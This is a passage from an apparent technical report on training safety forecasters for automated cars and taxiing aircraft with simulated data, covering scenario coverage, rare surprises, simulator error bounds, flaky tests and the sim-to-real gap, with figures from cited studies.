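In interviews for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of several companies that test automated driving systems, engineers said they keep adding scenarios from road data and from generators. None reported an established method for deciding when they had enough.

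### Quantities that nobody varied

The lane-keeping data cover every value of the few parameters they vary. The 31 laps include fog, rain and snow at every level of intensity, but every lap uses the same track and keeps the same weather throughout. More laps of this kind would not add a second track, fog that thickens halfway round, or rain and fog together.

The taxiing runs have the same limitation. Each has one value for cloud cover, so the sun never comes out partway through a run. Covering changing weather would be hard because the forecaster receives the scenario as a set of fixed values. Engineers would have to simulate the changes and also give the forecaster the weather at each time step.

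*BehAVExplor* (Cheng, Zhou and Xie, 2023) notes that a complex driving scenario can have hundreds or even thousands of attributes, so researchers cannot vary them all and pick the few that suit their purpose. For example, they vary the weather to test a camera network and the other cars to test a route planner.

The effect of an omitted quantity can be large. In *Safety-Critical Scenarios Emerge from Initial Scenes*, Wu, Wei and colleagues (2026) simulated a car with a simple rule-based driving policy, the part of the software that decides how to drive, in traffic scenes taken from recordings. The car collided in 0.3% of runs when the other vehicles used the same policy, and in 3.8% when they used an aggressive learned policy. By the study's definition, the car was at fault in only 0.1% of runs in both cases, but a collision forecaster also has to predict collisions that are not the car's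 fault. A forecaster trained only on runs where every vehicle used the rule-based policy would have had few examples of these.

#### A city without traffic lights

In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights across much of the city, and some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the street and added to the congestion. The company explained a few days later that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop and had crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. But a car sometimes sent a request to a remote employee to confirm that it could proceed, and so many requests arrived at once that the answers came late. Waymo had introduced these checks when its fleet was much smaller, and said it would adapt them to its current size.

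A list of scenario types might well have included a dark traffic light, and the developers would have been right to mark it as covered. They had apparently not tested well enough for the number of cars that needed help at the same moment. A simulation of one car could not have included this, however many junctions it contained, because the number depends on the whole fleet and not on any one car's surroundings. Nothing would have triggered an alarm from a collision forecaster either, since a stationary car at a safe distance from everything has an excellent safety score.

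#### Can a forecaster do without the cause?

A forecaster doesn't need an example of every cause, because it also receives the effects. If glare on a wet runway makes the position estimate drift away from the true distance, the drift may look much like the drift from an imaginary centreline. The forecaster could then raise a correct alarm even with no wet runways in its training data. Thousands of causes may lead to only a few dozen patterns of drift, which would make the task far more manageable than one would expect from the number of attributes.

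It would therefore make sense to measure coverage by what the system did, and Cheng and colleagues have done something similar for testing. Their tool cuts each simulated drive into short pieces, groups pieces with similar motion, and keeps a new scenario if it makes the car behave in a new way or brings it closer to a violation. On Apollo, the tool found an average of 61.8% more violations than the methods they compared it with, and 7.2 more distinct kinds of violation than the best of those methods.

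The argument holds only when warning signs appear early enough to act on. An unfamiliar cause may produce a familiar drift so quickly that the forecaster recognises it too late to prevent a violation. Other causes give no sign until the violation begins. If the runway lights fail while the aircraft is exactly on the centreline, nothing in its recent history distinguishes this run from a perfect one.

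### The heavy tail

Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon engineer who works on automated vehicle safety, has argued since 2018 that rare, unlisted situations may limit what testing can achieve. Developers usually find a problem, fix it and continue testing. This works well if a few kinds of surprise cause most of the failures, but badly if the surprises have a heavy tail, meaning that much of the risk comes from a very large number of kinds that are each extremely rare.

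The table compares two hypothetical cars that both meet a dangerous surprise once every 10,000 hours. The developers test each car for a million hours and permanently fix every kind of surprise they encounter.

| | Few kinds | Heavy tail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kinds of surprise | 10 | 10,000 |
| Each kind occurs once in | 100,000 hours | 100 million hours |
| Surprises during the test | about 100 | about 100 |
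| Different kinds found and fixed | 10 | about 100 |
| Surprises after the fixes | practically none | one in 10,100 hours |

The second team has made ten times as many repairs, and its car is 1% safer. Likewise, if a forecaster's developers simulate every surprise they meet and add the runs to the training data, they prepare it for a hundred kinds of surprise and leave out 9,900. Simulation helps developers add known surprises faster, but it can't identify the ones they haven't met.

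Koopman's argument depends on how heavy the tail is, which developers can estimate using a result by Alan Turing and I. J. Good. The probability that the next surprise will be of a new kind is roughly the share of all surprises so far whose kind has occurred exactly once. For the first car that share is close to zero, because each of the ten kinds has occurred about ten times. For the second it is about 99%. A team that carefully logs its surprises can therefore find out which car its own system resembles, although the answer again depends on how finely it sorts the surprises.

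The other replies are ways to make the tail matter less. One is that a vehicle can often handle a surprise without knowing specifically what it is. A car that brakes for any large obstacle doesn't have to recognize a kangaroo, which Hauer and colleagues mention as an object that can challenge a driving system simply because nobody thought of it. But the car still has to detect the animal and measure its distance correctly, and it may fail to do so when the object is unusual. Stopping also doesn't help with surprises like the San Francisco power cut, when the problem was that vehicles stopped.

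A second option is to narrow the operational design domain. An airport can ban automated taxiing in snow or when vehicles are working on the runway, and its fence keeps out most large animals. This makes the tail of rare situations lighter, but it also makes the system less useful, and whoever decides whether the conditions hold takes on part of the difficulty. Koopman's argument seems strong for cars in cities and much weaker for aircraft on a closed runway.

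### Runs from an older version

Hauer and colleagues illustrate the effect of a software update with a car that is meant to change lanes into the gap between two others. The first version of the software pulls in too close to the car in front, so the scenario reveals a fault. The second version keeps a larger distance, so the gap is too small and the car stays in its lane. The same scenario was an excellent test of the first version but no longer produces a lane change. Pretschner, Hauer and Schmidt generalise the point in a later article about recorded drives, concluding that reusing the recordings as tests is in general no better than random testing and that developers must derive new test cases for each new system.

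Developers who search for failures face the same difficulty. Wu and colleagues trained a generator to add one vehicle to a traffic scene, choosing a position and destination likely to endanger the tested car. The car came within three seconds of a collision in 5.64% of these runs, compared with 1.26% of runs on recorded scenes, averaged over 12 combinations of driving policies. They tuned the generator separately for each combination. They report that a generator tuned this way mainly finds the failures of one driving policy, and that the tuning does not transfer to policies the generator has not encountered.

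The paper mentions this in its discussion of limitations but gives no figures, so the size of the effect is unknown. The policies also differed a lot, since some followed fixed rules and others had learned by trial and error. Two successive versions of one network would presumably share more weaknesses. Still, the result is a problem for anyone who wants to build a permanent library of failures, because after an update some of the runs show violations that no longer happen, and the new version's own weaknesses are missing.

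How much a new network reduces a forecaster's accuracy depends on what the forecaster has learned. Suppose the old taxiing network failed on cloudy afternoons and the new one fails in low morning sun. A forecaster that had learned to expect trouble on cloudy afternoons would now raise false alarms at those times and miss violations in the morning. But the forecaster also receives the network's estimate and the true distance, and may have learned that a gap of 6 metres between them ends in a violation. That rule follows from the controller and the aircraft's motion, so it still holds for a new network as long as the controller stays the same.

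Developers can check whether the old forecaster still works by rerunning 200 of the old taxi scenarios with the new network, which takes about 11 hours of simulation, and testing the forecaster on the results. If its recall is about as high as before, they may need only a few new runs. If recall drops, they have to simulate the whole set again and repeat any searches they used to find failures.

#### Alarms that erase the evidence

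The monitored system also changes once the forecaster is in service. If an alarm stops the aircraft, the violation never happens, and the record of that run looks safe.

The earlier example of 1,000 moments, 100 of which come shortly before a violation, shows how this distorts new training data. The upper-quantile forecaster raised 130 alarms, 95 of them correct. If every alarm stops the aircraft, only the five violations it missed still occur. The new records then show a violation after 0.5% of the moments, although the risk without the forecaster is 10%. If engineers train a new forecaster on these records without accounting for the stops, it will learn that the other 95 situations are harmless. It will then stop raising alarms in them, and the violations that the alarms had prevented will occur again.

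Leaving out the 130 interrupted moments does not solve the problem. The remaining 870 contain five violations, or 0.57%, so the estimated risk is still about 17 times too low. The forecaster's interruptions removed the most dangerous moments and left only those it rated as safe.

When an alarm interrupts a run, engineers can recreate the situation in a simulator, switch the forecaster off and let the run continue to its natural end. This puts nobody at risk, but the result depends on how well they can reconstruct the moment of the alarm. They should also record every alarm and intervention in operation. Otherwise, the data won't distinguish an aircraft that stopped because of an alarm from one that stopped because it had arrived.

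### Leaving whole scenarios out of training

A test of coverage has to include something absent from the training data. Sharifi and colleagues tested on the last fifth of each run, so every scenario in the test had already appeared in training. The table lists stricter choices of test data.

| What the engineers leave out of training | Example | What a good score would support |
| --- | --- | --- |
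| The end of each run | Last 40 seconds of every taxi run | The forecaster can continue runs it has already learned from |
| Whole runs | 400 of the 1,996 taxi runs | It works on new runs in familiar conditions |
| A whole type of scenario | All laps in snow | It works in a kind of weather it has never encountered |
| A whole place | A second track or runway | It hasn't merely learned one road |
| A version of the component | All runs with the newest network | It can survive an update |

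At a minimum, engineers need to test a forecaster on whole runs left out of training. But if the test runs come from the same sampling scheme as the training runs, both sets lack the same situations, and even a perfect score doesn't show how well the forecaster would do in a missing situation, such as changing weather or a wet runway. Engineers can partly test this by leaving a type of situation they do have out of training. For example, they can train a lane-keeping forecaster on clear weather, rain and fog, test it on snow, and then repeat this with rain and fog each left out in turn.

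Even this supports only modest conclusions, because the relevant sample size is the number of types left out. If those types are a random sample of the ones the system will meet, a forecaster that works on a share q of all types has a probability qᵏ of succeeding on all k types left out. With fog, rain and snow left out, k is 3, and q³ stays above 5% for any q over 0.37. Three successes therefore show, with 95% confidence, only that the forecaster fails on no more than about 63% of types. To show with the same confidence that it works on at least 90% of them, engineers would need 29 types without a failure. The types left out are also hardly a random sample, because engineers can only leave out types they have already thought of.

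A type of situation also stops being useful for testing once engineers have acted on the result. If the forecaster fails in snow and they add snowy runs to the training data, the forecaster improves, but they need a different type of situation for the next test.

### Wide or concentrated variation

Engineers with a limited number of simulations can spread the runs over as many conditions as possible or concentrate them around known failures. *F4R* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches for a tabletop robot arm. It trained the arm's control policies, not forecasters of its failures, so the comparison is only indirect evidence about how to train forecasters.

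Their method starts with the real robot's failures. A vision-language model identifies from video recordings what went wrong, for example that a drawer stood at an unusual angle. The system rebuilds the scene in a simulator and varies only the conditions that seem to have caused the failure. The robot practises in these scenes and goes back to work, and its next failures start another round. For the comparison, Yu and colleagues trained a second policy with the same architecture, settings and amount of simulation, but varied the conditions broadly. They gave each policy 20 attempts at each task on the real robot.

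| Success rate on the real robot | Before extra training | Broad variation | Variation around failures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Familiar conditions, four tasks | 62.5% | 87.5% | 93.75% |
| Failure conditions, four tasks | 26.25% | 77.5% | 90.0% |
| – picking fruit | 40% | 90% | 100% |
| – placing a cup on a coaster | 35% | 70% | 95% |
| – stacking bowls | 30% | 70% | 80% |
| – putting a block in a drawer | 0% | 80% | 85% |

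Broad variation accounts for most of the improvement under the failure conditions. Concentration adds another 12.5 percentage points, raising successes from 62 to 72 in 80 attempts, and five of the ten extra successes come from the cup task. The 95% confidence interval for this difference runs from about 1 to 24 points, so the advantage is probably real but could be small. The difference in familiar conditions, 75 successes against 70, could easily be due to chance.

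The comparison also favours concentrated variation because Yu and colleagues tested the robot on the same kind of failures they had built its training scenes around. They did not test either policy on kinds of failure that were new to both the robot and its engineers, where broad variation might do better. While a robot policy learns how to succeed in a difficult scene, a forecaster has to tell dangerous scenes from safe ones. This gives it another reason to need variety, because runs clustered around a few failures contain a narrow selection of safe scenes.

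A sensible plan for training a forecaster would be to start with broad coverage, find the conditions in which it does badly, and spend the remaining runs on those conditions. Sharifi and colleagues propose something similar for cloudy afternoons. How well this works depends on how accurately the failures are diagnosed. In a separate check on 80 recordings, the model used by Yu and colleagues identified both the stage and the cause of the failure in 69 cases on the first attempt and in 74 after a second. Of the remaining six, four involved a slight shift of the camera and two a change in the light. Engineers who relied on this diagnosis would have varied the wrong conditions in those six cases.

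## What simulator fidelity means and how small errors accumulate

A simulated run can start from exactly the same scenario as a real run and still unfold differently. Fidelity is how closely the two agree, and the reality gap is the difference between them. No single number describes a simulator's overall fidelity, because a simulator that reproduces steering precisely may still render puddles badly.

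*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 235 studies, reports that researchers use "fidelity", "realism", "validity" and "sim2real" in overlapping or inconsistent ways. It defines fidelity as how accurately a model represents selected properties of the real system, and realism as a broader resemblance to that system. A runway image with beautiful clouds looks realistic, but if it lacks the rubber marks that mislead the position network, it has low fidelity in a property that matters for taxiing.

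The fidelity a simulator needs depends on its purpose. Engineers looking for faults can tolerate some failures that happen only in simulation, because they investigate each failure and can rule out a spurious one in a few hours. A forecaster, however, learns from every failure in its training data, including the spurious ones. It also needs the simulator to reproduce the seconds before a violation correctly, whereas a pass/fail test needs only the correct result. Some errors are harmless for both uses. For example, wrongly shaped clouds do not affect the training data if the network's estimates stay the same.

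### Inputs, outcomes and lead times

Errors can enter a simulated run through sensing, the vehicle's motion, the behaviour of other road users, or timing. These errors can give a training example the wrong inputs, the wrong outcome, or the wrong time between a warning sign and the violation. The table gives one invented case for each part of the simulation.

| Part of the simulation | Example of an error | Effect on the training example |
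| --- | --- | --- |
| Sensing | The simulated runway has no glare, so the network's position estimates are too accurate | Wrong inputs |
| Vehicle dynamics and actuation | The simulated tyres grip too well, and the aircraft turns back at 4.9 metres instead of 5.1 | Wrong outcome (safe instead of a violation) |
| Other road users | A simulated driver never brakes, and causes a collision that a real driver would have avoided | Wrong outcome (a violation instead of safe) |
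| Timing | Position data arrive instantly in the simulator but half a second late on the aircraft | Wrong lead time |

The timing error is easy to overlook because every recorded value can be correct. If the real position data arrive 0.5 seconds late and the forecast takes another 0.1 seconds, a violation that was 3 seconds away in training is only 2.4 seconds away when the alarm sounds. That is less than the 3-second minimum a person needs to take over. Engineers can correct this with little effort by measuring the delays on the aircraft and adding them to the simulated data.

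Research has largely neglected localisation, the estimation of the vehicle's own position. Of the 235 studies that Lambertenghi and colleagues surveyed, 84 deal only with perception, 21 deal only with actuation, and just two model the timing of the vehicle's computer. Seven examine localisation alongside other targets, and none treats it as the main concern. The lack of work on localisation matters for safety forecasters because the safety metric in operation comes from it.

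### How a small error per step grows

Small errors in each second of a simulation can add up to a large error over a whole run. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, has a standard result about this called the simulation lemma. Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced it in 2002, and *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) proved the tightest possible version.

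The calculation measures the error in one step by the total variation, e, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two models give to any event. Suppose that in the next second a simulated aircraft drifts left with probability 30.0%, goes straight with 40.0% and drifts right with 30.0%, while the real probabilities are 30.1%, 40.0% and 29.9%. Then e is 0.001. The overlap is the sum of the smaller probability for each outcome, here 30.0 + 40.0 + 29.9 = 99.9%, or 1 − e.

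The bound for a run of H steps follows from the overlap:

1. The probability of a particular run is the product of the probabilities of its steps.
2. For positive numbers, the smaller of two products is at least the product of the smaller factors: min(a·b, c·d) ≥ min(a, c) · min(b, d).
3. Each step therefore keeps at least a share 1 − e of the overlap so far, and after H steps the overlap is at least (1 − e)^H.
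4. The simulator and reality can disagree about the probability of an event only by as much as their distributions fail to overlap.

Hence, for any event during the H steps,

|simulated probability − real probability| ≤ 1 − (1 − e)^H ≤ H · e.

Lobel and Parr apply this argument to the system's state at a single moment. The argument extends to events such as "the aircraft breaks the limit at some point in the next H seconds" if the state includes everything that has happened so far and the error is at most e after every possible history, not just on average.

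| Error per step, e | Largest difference over 3 steps | Over 12 steps | Over 200 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.0001 | 0.03% | 0.12% | 2% |
| 0.001 | 0.3% | 1.2% | 18% |
| 0.01 | 3% | 11% | 87% |

The simpler bound, H · e, would give 200% for the last entry, but a difference between probabilities cannot exceed 100%. Lobel and Parr trace this to the older proofs, which keep adding errors even after the two distributions no longer overlap.

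Lobel and Parr show that the differences in the table can occur, using a system with two states. In a taxiing version of their example, the real aircraft always stays inside the limit, while the simulated one leaves it with probability 0.001 each second and never returns. After 200 seconds, 18% of the simulated runs contain a violation and none of the real ones do.

#### Is a 3-second forecast accurate enough?

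Simulator error is a good reason to use short forecast horizons. With e = 0.001 and the same observed history, the simulated probability of a violation over 3 seconds can differ from the real one by at most 0.3 percentage points, compared with 18 points for a forecast of the whole run.

A difference of 0.3 percentage points is large compared with the low probabilities at which a cautious forecaster raises an alarm, though it is small compared with a forecast of 50%. For example, a simulated probability of 0.5% could correspond to a real probability anywhere from 0.2% to 0.8%. If only one window in 10,000 precedes a violation, 0.3 percentage points is 30 times the base rate. To keep the difference below a tenth of that base rate, e would have to be below about 1 in 300,000. No developer could confirm such a small error from a moderate number of real runs.

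#### When total variation is too strict

Total variation treats two positions as completely different even if they are very close. If the simulated aircraft is always 2.000 metres from the centreline and the real one is always 2.001 metres from it, then e is 1 and the bound is useless. For smooth motion, a bound based on distance is more helpful. Lobel and Parr mention work by Asadi and others that adds up errors in this way.

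If the simulator adds an error of at most d at each step, and the system multiplies an existing deviation by at most K, the deviation after H steps is at most

d · (1 + K + K² + … + K^(H−1)).

The table uses an error of 1 centimetre per second.

| K | Deviation after 3 seconds | After 60 seconds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 (the system corrects deviations) | 2.7 cm | 10 cm |
| 1 (deviations persist) | 3 cm | 60 cm |
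| 1.05 (deviations grow) | 3.2 cm | 3.5 m |

A controller that steers back towards the centreline will usually shrink small deviations, so a long simulated taxi run can be more accurate than the probability bound suggests. In traffic, a few centimetres can determine whether a car clips a cyclist, and if that happens in only one of the two runs, they have little in common afterwards. In all three rows, though, the deviation after 3 seconds is about 3 centimetres, which is another reason to prefer short horizons.

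### A wet runway

The advantage of a short horizon depends on which part of the simulation is wrong. Suppose an aircraft is 4 metres from the centreline and points 3 degrees outward, and the simulator assumes a dry runway when the real one is wet. The table shows results from the taxiing equations when one thing changes at a time, with the same speed, wheelbase and one-second images as before.

| Distance from the centreline | After 1 s | After 2 s | After 3 s |
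| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simulated dry runway | 3.89 m | 3.57 m | 3.17 m |
| Wet runway, aircraft turns 20% less than commanded | 3.96 m | 3.73 m | 3.39 m |
| Wet runway, glare shifts the position estimate by 7 m | 4.34 m | 4.70 m | 5.05 m |

The loss of grip changes the final distance by 22 centimetres, and the aircraft still returns towards the centreline. The glare changes it by almost 1.9 metres and turns a safe outcome into a violation. In the last row, the network estimates that the aircraft is 3 metres on the wrong side of the centreline, and the controller acts on that position.

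This is consistent with the accumulation bound, because the next step includes the network's next estimate as well as the aircraft's movement. If glare produces an estimate that would almost never follow the same history in the simulator, e is close to 1, and even a one-second forecast can be completely wrong.

A wet runway also creates histories that the simulator never produced. The real estimates might jump by 7 metres for one image and then recover, several times a minute. The bound compares two continuations of the same history, so it doesn't cover how a forecaster will respond to a history unlike any in its training data. A similar gap persisted in the runs along an imaginary line, but one caused by glare can vanish in the next image, so the forecaster could raise a series of false alarms.

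Even familiar histories can occur with the wrong frequency in simulation. With e = 0.001, simulated and real runs can differ by 9.5% after 100 seconds, before the forecaster makes its prediction. Shortening the forecast horizon doesn't reduce this difference. Engineers would have to improve the simulated images, for example by checking the network's estimates on real photographs of wet runways and adjusting the simulated surface until the network makes similar errors on both.

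### Repeating the same test

Developers can look for some simulator faults without a real vehicle, most easily by running the same scenario several times with the same software. In *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023) call a test soft flaky if its safety metric varies between repetitions, and hard flaky if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails.

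In one example, a car in CARLA avoids the bicycle ahead in one run and hits it in the next. Both runs look plausible. In another, the car drives normally in the first run, but when the test is repeated it swerves off the road for no apparent reason, enters a parking lot and crashes into a building.

Such cases are common. Amini and colleagues found notable variation in the metric for 4% to 68% of tests across five test setups in the driving simulators CARLA and BeamNG. Between 1% and 74% of tests changed between pass and fail, depending on the setup and the requirement. A tiny change in the metric can change the verdict of a test near the threshold, so more tests can change verdict than show notable variation. The setup limited to lane keeping was the most stable. *Empirically evaluating flaky tests for autonomous driving systems in simulated environments* (Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin, 2025)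 found that 31.3% of benchmark scenarios were potentially flaky in CARLA, but none were in the MetaDrive simulator.

According to *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026), the causes include the physics calculation, image rendering and programs that run at the same time. Poor record-keeping can add to the problem. *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025) notes that CARLA does not record how many of the requested vehicles and pedestrians it actually placed in the scene. A training example might therefore list heavy traffic when the road was half empty.

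#### What to do with unstable tests

*Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) describes a dataset from which the researchers discarded flaky tests, 1% to 5% of the total. Every remaining test has a clear label, which is useful for predicting whether a test will fail. But discarding flaky tests could remove some of the most valuable data for a forecaster, because tests near the limit are the ones that can pass on one run and fail on the next, and a forecaster has to learn that such situations are uncertain.

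If three of ten repetitions of a scenario end in a violation, engineers should therefore keep all ten, so that the forecaster can learn a probability of about 30%. They should remove only runs with an obvious simulator fault, such as the crash into the building.

Keeping only the worst repetition is also a mistake in training data, although it helps testers find failures. Amini and colleagues found between 12 and 888 more failures when they repeated each random test and kept the worst result. But if a scenario fails in 10% of runs, the worst of ten repetitions will be a failure with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%. A forecaster trained on those results would learn to predict more than six times the true risk.

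A few repetitions often miss a modest instability. If a scenario fails in 10% of runs, two repetitions give the same result 82% of the time, and ten repetitions all pass 35% of the time. Engineers need 29 repetitions for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Repeating all 1,996 taxi runs 29 times each would take more than 3,000 hours, but repeating 100 scenarios ten times each takes about 56 hours and gives a reasonable estimate of how common instability is. Amini and colleagues also trained classifiers to identify flaky tests from a single run, with F1 scores (which weight precision and recall equally) of 82% to 96% in three setups. Developers could use such a classifier to decide which scenarios to repeat.

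A simulator can give stable results and still be inaccurate. For example, one that doesn't model glare will leave it out of every run. Perfect repeatability can also be a disadvantage, because real runs of the same scenario vary with gusts of wind and small differences in the road surface. If this variation is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, the 0.995-quantile lies about 26 centimetres above the median. A forecaster trained on runs without this variation could place its upper quantile too low and miss violations. Lambertenghi and colleagues point out that more repetitions reduce the uncertainty from random variation but not from errors in the model.

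### Running the test in a second simulator

Running a test in a second simulator can reveal errors that repeating it in the first does not. In *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025) used three simulators to test one lane-keeping network on the same 70-metre road with three curves. The car stayed in its lane in Udacity but left it in BeamNG and in Donkey, a simulator for a small self-driving model car.

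They then searched for failures of three lane-keeping systems, where a failure meant that the car was more than 2.2 metres from the centre of its lane. They called a failure valid only if it was not specific to one simulator. On average, 47% of the failures found with a single simulator were valid. More than half of the failures found this way could therefore be quirks of the simulator, which is a serious problem for training a forecaster on them.

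Two methods did better:

- *Digital siblings*, an earlier method by Biagiola and others, searches in each of two simulators separately and then repeats the resulting tests in the other. In this comparison, 65% of its failures were valid.
- *MultiSim*, the new method, runs every candidate test in both simulators during the search and favours tests on which they agree. It reached 70%.

The results vary widely around the average, and a pair of simulators that works well for one system can be a poor choice for another. MultiSim reached 99% with BeamNG and Donkey for a network based on Dave-2, but only 25% with the same pair for a system that combines a planned path with direct control commands. The best pair for that second system was BeamNG and Udacity, at 80%.

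#### What agreement and disagreement prove

When two simulators give different violation rates, at least one of them must be wrong by at least half the difference. If violations occur in 50% of runs in one simulator and 30% in the other, at least one rate differs from the real rate by 10 percentage points or more. Even similar rates can both be far from the real one, because the simulators may share an error, such as leaving out puddles on a wet runway.

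Sorokin and colleagues encountered a version of this problem. One of their driving systems had image-processing layers trained in CARLA, and it failed consistently in all three of the other simulators. They retrained it on data from those simulators before the main experiment. The original failures probably came from unfamiliar images, but they would have counted as a genuine defect if agreement between simulators were the only criterion.

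The digital siblings study found that the combined predictions of two simulators matched a digital twin better than those of either simulator alone. But the digital twin, a virtual copy of a small-scale vehicle, is another simulation. Lambertenghi and colleagues conclude that the reported benefits of using several simulators do not establish agreement with physical tests, and that establishing it requires a comparison with real vehicles.

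A second simulator is probably more useful for testing a forecaster than for filtering its training data. Developers could train on runs from one simulator and measure recall and precision on runs from another. A large drop would suggest that the forecaster has learned peculiarities of the first simulator. If developers trained only on violations that occur in both simulators, they would tend to lose borderline cases, where a small difference between the simulators changes the outcome.

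### Credibility for a stated use

Assessors of automated vehicles ask whether a simulator is credible for a particular use, since no simulator is accurate in every respect. According to Lambertenghi and colleagues, guidelines from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe, which oversees international vehicle regulations, recommend that developers compare virtual tests with physical ones and justify any conclusion that goes beyond the scenarios they compared. Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars, has a virtual testing protocol that combines an assessment of the simulation model with physical checks.

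Both documents concern simulated tests as evidence about a vehicle. The survey's account of these documents does not mention using simulated data to train a monitor, and a simulator's approval for testing would be weak evidence that it is suitable for training. For example, Euro NCAP's protocol permits idealised perception, in which the simulated car has perfect information about its surroundings. This can be reasonable when testing how a car brakes after it detects an obstacle, but a forecaster trained on such runs would have no examples of the perception errors it is supposed to recognise.

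To show that a simulator is suitable for training, a developer could start from a narrow claim, such as "on a dry runway in daylight, after the same 9 seconds of history, the simulated aircraft breaks the 5-metre limit within 3 seconds about as often as the real one". To check this claim, the developer would compare the network's errors on real and simulated images, how the real and simulated aircraft move in the 3 seconds after the same steering commands, and how long each signal takes to arrive in both systems. The developer could set a limit for each kind of error by deliberately adding it to the simulation and finding how large it can become before the forecaster misses more violations.

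Lambertenghi and colleagues found that 132 of the 235 studies compared simulation directly with reality, but only 61 reported measurements from more than one of four areas: sensing, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. Even a study that measures two of these areas may not show that an error in one causes a change in the other. Improving image quality can leave the car's behaviour unchanged, while a small timing error can change the result of a test near a braking threshold.

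Such evidence applies to particular versions of the simulator and the system. A simulator update that improves the rendering of wet surfaces might also change how dry ones look, and a retrained network might respond to details that the old one ignored. Lambertenghi and colleagues recommend that developers record which comparisons support which claims, so that after an update they can repeat only the affected ones.

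## Whether simulated failures and forecasters carry over to real machines

A comparison of simulated and real runs can answer any of three questions:

1. Does the system behave alike in both?
2. Do the same conditions make it fail in both?
3. Does a forecaster trained on simulated runs work on real ones?

Testing a forecaster on real runs is the only direct check of whether its simulated training data are good enough. There is more evidence on how well simulated behaviour and failures match real ones, but it can lead to the wrong conclusion.

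Suppose a simulated aircraft and a real one both leave the centreline in low sun, but the simulated one drifts for ten seconds first and the real one swerves within two. Low sun causes both failures, yet a forecaster trained in the simulator would warn too late. A forecaster could still work well if the two aircraft fail in different weather, as long as the same kind of drift comes before both failures.

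### How alike the vehicles behave

*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) tested a small self-driving car in four ways, replacing simulated parts with real ones step by step.

| Test method | Vehicle | Camera and depth images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pure simulation | Simulated | Simulated |
| Vehicle-in-the-loop | Real | Simulated |
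| Mixed reality | Real | Real, with simulated obstacles added |
| Real driving | Real | Real |

The car was a Donkey Car, an open-source model car that comes with its own simulator. It drove on two indoor tracks, the main one 4 by 4 metres, while motion-capture cameras measured its position to within a millimetre. The researchers tested two driving systems. One was a neural network of the Dave-2 type, which drove from camera images and was trained on nearly 180,000 images from the real track. The other detected obstacles with a depth sensor and used conventional software to plan a path around them.

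Given the same throttle commands, the simulated car travelled 30% further than the real one. Its turning radius was 45% too small on left turns but only 14% too small on right turns. The researchers suspect that the simulator's settings had been tuned on right turns. These errors almost disappear in vehicle-in-the-loop tests, because a real car carries out the commands.

The researchers compared whole paths using the Fréchet distance, which is the length of the shortest leash that would let a person walk one path and a dog the other without either turning back. With one obstacle on a bend and another just after it, the distance between the camera network's path in pure simulation and its real path was 3.25 metres, on a track 4 metres wide. In the vehicle-in-the-loop tests it was 3.55 metres, so using a real car with simulated images did not bring the path closer to the real one. In mixed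 reality the distance was 0.30 metres.

So most of the difference came from the images rather than the car's motion. The depth-sensor system gave a similar result. When the researchers gave it the exact obstacle positions, both in simulation and in reality, the distance between its simulated and real paths fell from 1.37 to 0.25 metres. This fits the wet-runway example, in which glare changed the outcome far more than lost grip did.

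The setup probably exaggerates the effect, because the camera network was trained only on real images and the simulator's graphics are fairly simple. Mixed reality also had a built-in advantage, since most of each image came from the real camera.

#### Separate networks for each world

An earlier study of the same kind of car, *Mind the Gap!* (Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella, 2021), avoided the problem of unfamiliar images by training separate networks for the simulator and the real car, which was a sixteenth of full size. Each set had three networks of different designs, trained on 30 laps of human driving in that setting. All six networks then drove 50 laps of an 11-metre track without leaving it.

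The steering angles in simulation and on the real car were statistically indistinguishable, but the cars' positions in the lane differed significantly. The real car took sharper angles and corrected itself more often, perhaps because of camera noise and mechanical delays. Engineers who compared only the networks' outputs would have concluded that the simulator matched reality.

The networks were also less certain on the real car, as measured by Monte Carlo dropout. If a monitor uses such a measure, an alarm threshold set in the simulator would be too low for the real car and cause extra false alarms. Developers could reset the threshold with a few hours of ordinary real driving.

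Stocco and colleagues used simulated data to develop a way to measure the real car's distance from the lane centre. They recorded simulated images with exact positions, used a neural network to make the images look real, and trained a second network to estimate the position from them. On 6,638 real images, the second network's average error was 2.3 centimetres, or 4% of the road's width. This is a good sign for forecasters that lack an independent measurement of the safety metric. However, the test was easy because the researchers took the real images on the training track with the car placed by hand.

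### Whether the same conditions cause failures

Lambertenghi and colleagues counted a run as a failure if the car hit an obstacle or left its lane. The table gives the number of failed runs.

| | Real driving | Pure simulation | Vehicle-in-the-loop | Mixed reality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Camera network, obstacles on straights | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera network, obstacles at a bend | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
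| Camera network, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not tested | 3 of 3 |
| Depth-sensor system, obstacles on straights | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Depth-sensor system, obstacles at a bend | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Depth-sensor system, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not tested | 0 of 3 |

Pure simulation produced failures that never happened on the real track, and it produced none in two situations where the real car failed at least half the time. A forecaster trained on the camera network's simulated runs would have learned to predict failure at the bend but not in the unfamiliar room, the opposite of what happened with the real car.

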